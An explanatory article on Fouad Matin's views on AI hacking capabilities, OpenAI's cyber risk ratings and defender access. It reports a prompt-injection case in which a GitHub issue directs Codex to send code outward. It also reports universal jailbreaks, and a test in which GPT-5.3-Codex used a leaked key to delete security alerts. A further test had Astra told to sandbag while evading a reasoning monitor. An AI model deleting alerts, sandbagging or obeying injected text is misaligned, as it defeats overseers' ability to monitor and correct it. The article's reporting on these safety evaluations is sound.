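# Fouad Matin on the rising cyber capabilities of frontier AI models and giving defenders access to them

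## Who is Fouad Matin, and what has he said about AI and hacking?

Fouad Matin is a security engineer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2025 and 2026 he spoke publicly for the company about AI models that can find and use weaknesses in software. He holds that models can attack more when they can work on a task for longer without help, but that a properly defended system should still catch much of what this makes possible. He also believes every security team should have capable AI tools to protect its systems, without anyone choosing which teams deserve them.

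### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. For example, an online shop might show one customer's order to any other customer who changes a number in the page's address. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause some other effect. In the shop's case, it could be a short script that tries each number and copies every order. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no update exists to fix it.

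Researchers often measure hacking skill with *capture-the-flag* (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must break into a test system and recover a hidden piece of text. The text proves that the break-in worked, so scoring is simple. OpenAI shared its models' scores on one such challenge with the news site Axios for a December 2025 story, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Matin also gave Axios an interview for the story.

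Much security work is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both defence and attack. The shop's scanning software, for example, may list thousands of possible flaws, far more than the staff can fix in a week. A good way to learn which ones matter is to write an exploit and see whether it works, which is also what a thief would do. Clint Gibler, who leads cyber work at OpenAI, said in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026), a panel recorded at the Black Hat security conference, that a company with perhaps 10,000 flagged vulnerabilities can set its priorities by proving that some of them are exploitable.

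Robby Winchester of the security firm SpecterOps, on the same panel, said consent separates the two uses. Firms like SpecterOps run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a client's systems and are legal only with the client's agreement. The same testers would be committing a crime if they did the same things a week after the agreement ended. The commands don't show whether the client has agreed, so a request for an exploit often isn't enough for an AI model to identify which kind of user wrote it. OpenAI has responded by verifying the people who want fewer restrictions.

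### From access control to cyber

Before joining OpenAI, Matin co-founded Indent with Dan Gillespie and ran it as chief executive. Indent made software for controlling which employees could open which company systems, and for how long. In *Indent raises $5.6m for on-demand access control*, Matin and Gillespie described companies that approved requests slowly and gave staff more access than they needed. With Indent's software, an engineer who needed to read a live server's logs could ask for permission through an app. A reviewer received the request on Slack, the workplace chat service, and could grant access there for a limited time.

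AI Engineer's *Fouad Matin*, a speaker profile from a conference for people who build AI software, summarises his view that strict procedures lead to loose security, because organisations leave broad permissions switched on permanently when the proper way to get access is cumbersome. OpenAI's later scheme for verified security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, involves a similar trade-off between control and ease of access, although Matin has not drawn that comparison in his known remarks.

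In his talk at the AI Engineer conference, transcribed in *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025), Matin said he ran a security start-up for about six years, joined OpenAI's security team, and then moved to a new group called Agent Robustness and Control. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or visiting websites. The group was part of post-training, the stage at which a lab shapes a model's behaviour after the model has learned from a large body of text. Matin also worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and on Codex CLI, an open-source version that runs on the user's own computer.

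In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* called him "a cyber researcher at OpenAI", and the AI Engineer profile lists him as Cyber Team Lead for that year's conference. In June OpenAI hired senior people from outside. Gibler announced his move from the software-security company Semgrep in the tl;dr sec newsletter *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*. Gibler described the job as leading OpenAI's cyber efforts alongside Mike Aiello, a former chief technology officer of the security company Secureworks. By August CyberWire was introducing Gibler as OpenAI's Cyber Lead.

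Gibler did not mention Matin in the announcement. Matin's latest title on record is "Cyber Team Lead." He may still lead a team under the newcomers, or he may have changed jobs.

### The 2025 talk

Matin's longest public statement is a talk of about fourteen minutes at the AI Engineer World's Fair in early June 2025. He mainly discusses attacks on AI agents and hardly mentions attacks carried out by them.

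He opened by predicting that "every agent will become a code-executing agent". He reasoned that labs were training models to write and run code, and that code had turned out to be an efficient way to do jobs unrelated to software. He gave the example of a question about a picture. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, worked only from the image as the user supplied it. The later o3 could write a small program to crop the image or extract its text, and did so without being told to in the prompt.

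Code also made agents simpler to build. Developers had been linking separate stages: one model sorted the request, the software loaded a prompt and tools for that type of task, a loop ran until the job seemed finished, and another model wrote the reply. Matin said developers generally no longer needed these separate stages, because a reasoning model could choose its own tools and decide when to write code.

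Matin called that convenience remote code execution, a security term that usually describes an intruder running code on someone else's machine, one of the worst things an intruder can achieve. Developers were now deliberately building the same ability into their products, and he wanted them to think about how it could backfire.

He called two linked dangers, prompt injection and data exfiltration, "probably number one in our priority queue". Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Data exfiltration means stealing data by sending it out of the system that holds it. In his example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug and links to the bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the report, a stranger has instructed the agent to post the latest code change to an outside web address. Codex obeys because OpenAI trained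 it to follow instructions closely.

The user asked for something innocent, and the stranger didn't have to break into anything. The theft works because, in a single session, the agent reads text from strangers, can see private code and can reach the internet. Matin therefore named internet access as probably the most likely route for both dangers. He also mentioned ordinary mistakes, such as an agent accidentally installing a malicious package, and agents that escape the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

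OpenAI was training its models to recognise suspicious instructions, but Matin did not want anyone to depend on that alone. He said the most "deterministic and authoritative" control is one that the surrounding system enforces. In the GitHub example, Codex "shouldn't even be able to make a call" to the outside address. Blocking that address works even if the model rejects one wording of a malicious instruction but follows another.

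He therefore advised developers to give the agent its own isolated computer, switch off or limit its internet access, and have a person review its work, though not every trivial command, because nobody wants to click "approve" all day. He thought using one language model to monitor another was valuable but "not quite there yet" compared with a fixed rule.

OpenAI's practice has changed on that last point. In August 2026, Gibler recommended a Codex setting in which a second model evaluates the agent's actions as it works. But Gibler also told companies to restrict what any single person or agent can do, which is close to Matin's advice from a year earlier.

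In the June 2025 talk, Matin treated an agent's ability to run code unattended for a long time as a benefit, provided that the network was off. Six months later he named the same ability as the main reason for concern about the models' hacking skills. It gives an agent much of what an intruder needs, as well as what a programmer needs. His trust in enforced limits also resembles his later claim that a defended environment would catch such attacks. However, a company can cut the connection of an agent it runs itself, whereas it controls only its own side when someone else's agent attacks it.

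### His statements by date

Beyond the talk, Matin's known remarks on AI and hacking come from the December 2025 Axios interview, a press briefing in April 2026 and a post on X that May. The text of the post comes from *GPT-5.5-Cyber Now in Limited Preview for Defenders Securing Critical Infrastructure*, where OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) quoted it.

| Date | Occasion | Substance | Whose words |
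|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | Conference talk | All agents will run code; the system around them should enforce the limits | His, in the transcript from AI Engineer; the article above the transcript is the conference's paraphrase |
| December 2025 | Interview with Axios | Longer independent work drives the risk; defended environments would catch such attacks | His, in two quotations; "more easily defended" is the reporter's paraphrase |
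| 14 April 2026 | Press briefing, in Axios | Every team needs the means to secure its systems; nobody should pick "winners and losers" | His, in two quoted sentences |
| 7 May 2026 | Post on X, in Brockman | OpenAI is releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber to some defenders; another version suits developers better | His post, but the first sentence nearly repeats OpenAI's announcement |

The December story needs the most careful reading because it mixes Matin's remarks with a report that OpenAI had shared with Axios. The CTF scores and the warning that coming models could reach "high" cyber risk come from the report. "High" is the second-highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous capabilities. Matin himself said what was driving the trend and how well defenders could cope with it.

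In April, Matin's public remarks closely matched OpenAI's. He told reporters that security "is a team sport", and two days later OpenAI used the same phrase in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). He may have been using a line the company had prepared, or the company may have adopted his. His objection to picking winners also fits the principle of "democratized access" in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, which the company published on the day of the briefing. It is safer to read his April remarks as statements of OpenAI's policy than as independent opinions.

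The overlap is even clearer in May, when Matin wrote that OpenAI was rolling out the model "in limited preview to defenders responsible for securing critical infrastructure". The same words appear in OpenAI's announcement of the same day, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. His closing remark, "It's a very good model", sounds most like Matin himself. From its place in the post, he seems to have meant GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, the version he recommended to developers, and not GPT-5.5-Cyber. Brockman's similar comment, "It's a very capable model", was about GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' report on the launch, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), relied on the press release and an unnamed source and did not quote Matin.

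Apart from the talk, Matin has only seven published sentences about models as hacking tools. He was speaking about his employer's products in all of them, and he gave no data. He has also given older interviews, including one with Gillespie for Software Engineering Daily, but that one was about Indent and access control. No known essay or paper by Matin sets out the case at length, so the position at the start of this section is reconstructed from remarks he made months apart. In December he said that defended systems would catch these attacks, and in April he said that every team needed the means to defend itself. He has not publicly explained how the first claim relates to the second.

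## Does longer independent work make models better attackers, and are such attacks easy to catch?

In December 2025 Matin told Axios that "the model's ability to work for extended periods of time" was the "forcing function" pushing up the risk of AI hacking. He also said that the brute-force attacks this makes possible, which try one option after another until something works, are easier to defend against. "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily," he said.

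An agent that works for hours can try many more ways into a network, but each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Whether that favours the attacker depends on how much the models need brute force and how many targets have someone monitoring alarms.

### What the test scores measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post from the same day, gives the figures behind the claim about endurance. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model built for long tasks, scored 76% in November.

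For both tests, OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and a set of public challenges. Each challenge involved breaking into a web application, taking a program apart to find its flaw, or defeating a piece of cryptography. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which is how often a model solves a challenge at least once in twelve tries. Allowing twelve tries already raises the score. A model that solves a challenge on one try in ten will solve it at least once in twelve tries about 72% of the time, so a defender can infer little from a score of 76% about how often a single try works.

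OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the model, uses nearly the same method as the August card for GPT-5, so the scores are roughly comparable. But the rise from 27% to 76% overstates how far OpenAI's best models had come in three months, because the older o3 model had the best score in the August card on the professional-level challenges, the only level that OpenAI still reported in November.

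### Endurance or skill

The newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could also work for much longer. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking fills the window quickly because the commands print long logs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained for compaction, which condenses its history when the window fills up so that it can continue. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows. OpenAI called the model's improvement at long tasks "one of the primary causes" of its higher scores, which supports Matin but leaves room for other causes.

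The best evidence for Matin comes from Irregular, an outside security lab that tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction. The model did slightly worse than GPT-5 on Irregular's challenges. It solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges, where GPT-5 had solved 11, and none of the six hard ones, where GPT-5 had solved one. Irregular used different challenges from OpenAI's, which may explain part of the contrast, but the large gain disappeared when the model couldn't work at full length. An August result also supports Matin. A smaller version of GPT-5 beat the full model at attacking simulated networks, and OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the full model made shorter runs.

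The models' skill seems to have grown too. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI released between the two models, scored 50% without the new training in compaction, so nearly half of the rise came before that training. METR, a research group that measures how long a task models can complete, had compaction available and found it made no significant difference on software tasks. OpenAI did not report a score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same challenges with a single context window, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 49 points came from working longer.

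By July 2026, endurance was no longer the main limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searched for flaws in widely used and well-protected software, including web browsers, for days at a time. Sol kept the searches going and found credible leads, but it didn't turn any of them into a complete attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol was already searching widely enough, and that the main bottleneck was judgement in choosing which leads deserved more work and turning a crash into an exploit.

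The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models given the same allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long a human expert would need for the tasks that each model could complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. A bigger allowance can't explain that growth, though newer models may make better use of the same allowance.

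### How far the models have come since

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network of around 20 machines. The model has to steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to The Decoder.

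OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. The AI Security Institute separately scored GPT-5.5 at 3 in 10, so a difference of one or two successes means little. Extra effort still helped on this test. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens and thought they would probably do better with more.

In December 2026, two models broke through a much harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 it completed before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

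The "extended periods" that concerned Matin can now be as short as little more than five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a setup error had given the model a head start and the institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement of 5 November 2026, introduced a model trained to find flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level on its risk scale, and has released it only to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists these results from the announcement:

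- On ExploitGym, which gives a model a known flaw and asks for a working exploit, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.
- It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 exploits with the same harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools.
- It found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

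OpenAI kept the harness the same for the Linux comparison, so most of that gain probably comes from the model itself. In July, Sol had also failed most often at turning a flaw into an exploit.

Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he told a US House subcommittee that the abilities of models released up to June 2026 followed a longstanding trend, with no sudden jump in any of them. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that leading models would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later. Most scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos model scored 93%. Meserole described a similar rise in the number of software flaws AI found, from one in the database program SQLite in 2024 to 15 zero-days in a university study and about 20 flaws found by a Google system in 2025.

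Meserole's main numerical evidence concerns software engineering, and results on hacking tests fit his argument less well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above the AI Security Institute's trend line, and the institute couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Meserole also spoke before the Zero Energy and GPT-6 Cyber results. But he may be right that nobody should have been surprised, because the institute's earlier trend was already steep, at nearly sixfold a year.

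### How detection changes the odds

As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt to break into a network has a 1% chance of success. Without detection, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Suppose each try also has a 5% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack even if that try would have worked. The chance of success within 100 tries falls to about 16%. With a 0.5% chance of detection, it is about 52%.

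| Chance of detection on each try | Success within 100 tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Certain in the end |
| 0.5% | 52% | 67% |
| 5% | 16% | 16% |

On the well-watched network, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded or lost access by the hundredth try, so a model that could work ten times as long would gain almost nothing. Greater skill would still help, because if each try worked 5% of the time instead of 1%, the attacker would succeed before detection about 49% of the time.

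Matin's reassurance therefore holds best for a clumsy attacker on a closely watched network. It weakens as models need fewer tries, and the 2026 results have moved in that direction.

### What a defended environment would catch

Hardly any of these test results show how often a defender would notice the attack. In the November 2025 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a model. The Last Ones has no active defenders either, and Thesis9 pointed out that no security team was watching Zero Energy. In its report on the pace of progress, the AI Security Institute said it was adding active defences to its tests, and that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

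Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol give Matin some support, because the model was worse at hiding than at breaking in. It averaged 98% on attacking networks and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on evasion, which means avoiding security controls and monitoring. Sol also never finished a range called Doing Life, where every machine had antivirus software, although OpenAI reported that it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. But defenders would not catch a model "pretty easily" if it succeeds at more than half of its evasion challenges.

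The bigger gap in his claim is that an attacker can do much of the work where the target can't see it. Anyone can download the code of Linux or Firefox and have an agent search it for flaws for weeks on a private computer, where all the failed tries go unseen. In the invented example, the attacker would make 100 tries privately and then attack the target once, with a 5% chance of detection. The overall chance of success would be about 60%, compared with 16% for an attacker who made every try on the target's network. GPT-6 Cyber's Linux and Firefox results come from this kind of search.

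Matin may not have meant to include it, since he was talking about brute force against a defended environment. If so, his statement covers only the noisy part of an attack.

Criminals appear to have begun using AI to develop exploits, a stage of an attack that is hard to detect. In May 2026 Google's security researchers said they had identified the first zero-day exploit developed with AI and may have stopped attackers from using it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic’s Mythos*. Even if they did catch it in time, few potential victims have a security team like Google's.

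Many organisations struggle with much more basic defence. In the post that accompanied Matin's interview, OpenAI described defenders as "often outnumbered and under-resourced". Meserole was most worried about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have ignored because the work wasn't worth the reward. Automation reduces that work and lets an attacker try many places at once. Even with the 16% chance from the example, someone who attacked ten equally well-watched organisations would have about an 82% chance of getting into at least one. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

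In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a library of AI tools. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat conference that "fully automated offensive attacks are real now", as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported. He said OpenAI had slowed its research and greatly increased monitoring of its own agents. Brockman wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

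That admission makes it harder to rely on Matin's confident remark from seven months earlier, although he was describing weaker models. But Dalton said agents are still limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can reach, so he recommended old measures such as dividing networks into separate parts and giving each account only the access it needs. Matin had given developers similar advice about their own agents in his 2025 talk. Such measures can hold an intruder back even when nobody has noticed the attack.

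## How does OpenAI decide that a model's cyber capability is dangerous?

OpenAI compares test results and expert assessments with two written thresholds, High and Critical, and its leaders make the final decision. The tests rarely prove that a model has crossed a threshold. In February and August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model had crossed one. The rating determines which safeguards a model needs. Even a Critical model can go on general release if OpenAI's leaders think its safeguards are good enough.

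### The two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking today. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, which have fair protection against intruders, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. For example, a model that broke into thousands of online shops through one known flaw, without human guidance, might qualify even if each break-in were simple.

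The Critical level is for dangers with no real precedent. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rates what a model is able to do, so it tests versions that rarely refuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced security requests in testing and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. OpenAI still rated both High.

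For a High model, OpenAI must secure the model against threats such as theft, and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI also needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model before using it widely inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Those safeguards apply during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

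In the December 2025 post that accompanied Matin's interview, OpenAI defined High more plainly, as the level at which a model can write working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

The post's definition is easier to picture than the Framework's, but it covers a slightly different set of models. The model that hacks the shop uses a known flaw, so it could be High under the Framework but not under the post. A model that helped a skilled spy without automating anything could be High only under the post. The post's wording about zero-days also comes close to the Framework's definition of Critical. OpenAI used the Framework's wording for its later ratings, so the post is best read as a loose summary.

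### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI's main commitment in the post was to plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. None had at the time.

One reason to start early is that OpenAI spent months building the safeguards for its first High model. Another is that users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Restricting a model also won't take back an exploit that an attacker has already used it to write.

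The post describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, while still helping with teaching and defence. Automated systems monitor its products for suspicious activity. When they detect it, OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model, or refer the account for enforcement. Enforcement combines software with human review. Outside specialists, known as red teams, try to get past all the layers together, as a determined attacker would.

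OpenAI admitted that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company tuned its monitoring system to accept false alarms in return for catching more abuse. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring model still caught only 78% of the risky requests, and 63% of the requests it flagged were not risky.

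Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a safeguard across many requests. They found six that worked on every example they had to try. OpenAI said it would fix these jailbreaks but decided they did not justify delaying the release, since a user who got past the monitor would still face other layers of protection. The UK AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests.

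### How the ratings rose

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

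GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reported eight days after the post. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February.

To rate GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI first looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills, and it used one test for each:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws:** On professional-level CTF challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
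- **Consistency:** On CVE-Bench, which involves breaking into web applications that have real flaws, it scored 90%, up from 87%.
- **Complete attacks:** It succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8.

OpenAI said the model passed all three thresholds, but the card's text doesn't give the pass marks. The card does give one for a biology test, 36.4%, which about a fifth of human experts exceeded. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High level because of its consistency. If that was due to its CVE-Bench score, the pass mark was above 87% and no higher than 90%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran.

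OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High cyber capability, partly because its simulated networks were undefended.

Irregular's outside tests were less conclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It also scored lower on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the comparison is rough.

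One of OpenAI's simulated attacks helps explain its caution. GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and the model failed after the company fixed the error.

OpenAI also classified GPT-5.4 as High. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below Critical because it could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

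That changed with Astra, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also used several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. This evidence is much more direct than what OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI still needed some judgement to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems.

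According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired its CTF and CVE-Bench tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum. Astra then got 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While taking that test, Astra found and used two zero-days.

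The December forecast held up well and was, if anything, too modest. OpenAI treated a model as High eight weeks after the post, and in under nine months it rated one Critical, a level the post had not mentioned. The High rating in February is only weak evidence that the forecast was right, because OpenAI made both the forecast and the rating, and it lacked definitive evidence for the rating. The browser attack and Astra's later success on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network are much stronger evidence.

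### Why a Critical model can be released

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September 2026, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. In December 2025, Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to approved customers in November 2026.

Axios' description may come from the Framework's first version, in which OpenAI (2023) limited development and deployment by level of risk. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can release a Critical model if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must also have such safeguards during development. One safeguard the Framework recognises is giving a model only to people OpenAI trusts. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber in this way because of concerns that the model could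 supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

OpenAI separated general use of Astra from advanced security work, which it first opened to a small group of testers. It required safeguards that would stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and quickly contain Astra if it took harmful actions on its own. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't give a minimum score for either requirement, so readers can't tell how OpenAI decided the safeguards were sufficient.

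Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. In April 2025, it expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning about Astra, still promised a revision. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

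OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's development without stopping it. That may still comply, because OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until September and the halt ends once it has specified suitable safeguards. However, OpenAI itself decides when it has specified suitable safeguards.

### Who checks OpenAI's judgement

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by company leaders for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers examine a model when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

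A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague". It argued that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk is the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase does little to specify what OpenAI must do. The post also criticised the security rules for lacking accountability.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports that criticism. The Framework's required safeguards for High cyber models include protections against the model's own harmful actions during large-scale internal use. In the February card, OpenAI wrote that this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant only models that could also work independently over long periods. The Framework mentions that combination in its description of the risk, but not in its list of required safeguards.

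OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that it had no robust test for such independence, and that its internal monitoring, which checked activity afterwards, was inadequate for the safeguards. In effect, OpenAI narrowed its rule while it could not meet the broader version. Five months later, models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, the kind of danger those safeguards are meant to address.

OpenAI answers concerns about rating its own models by noting that it publishes its results, brings in outside experts and lets employees report violations. It gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This openness is useful, and it is why the public knows about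 the jailbreaks. But under the Preparedness Framework, outside testers can only inform OpenAI's decision.

Judging by its record, OpenAI doesn't seem to habitually rate its models too low. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High despite doubts about whether the model belonged in that category, and it delayed Astra even though this was a considerable sacrifice. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The weaker part of the system is how OpenAI decides that its safeguards are sufficient, for which it has published few fixed standards.

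Future models may also get lower ratings than they should if they can hide what they are able to do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did.

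## Should defenders get the strongest tools first, and who counts as a defender?

OpenAI thinks defenders should get the strongest tools first. It counts people as defenders if they pass an identity check, secure their accounts and attest that they have permission for their work. The case for this is good if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. There is plenty of evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws, but much less about how many they have fixed.

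### The argument for going first

The argument starts from the overlap between attack and defence. Because some requests could serve either purpose, a model can't refuse them all without failing honest users, or answer them all without also helping attackers.

Attackers will probably get these skills anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* predicted that other developers would soon offer many capable models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't apply to those models. In April, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks expected a rival to Anthropic's new Mythos model within weeks or months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That summer, Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading ones in cyber ability.

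If that is right, holding a model back only gives defenders more time, and the benefit depends on how they use that time. A company that finds and fixes a flaw this month is protected from an attacker who finds the same flaw months later. OpenAI therefore wants access to depend on who is asking and how they use the model, as well as on what the model can do.

"Defenders first" means that defenders get the tools before everyone else. A company could follow that rule by giving its best model to a few dozen large firms. Matin called for broader access at the press briefing on 14 April 2026. He said OpenAI must make sure "every single team is empowered to secure their systems", Axios reported. He added, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI wrote the same day that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

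### How access changed

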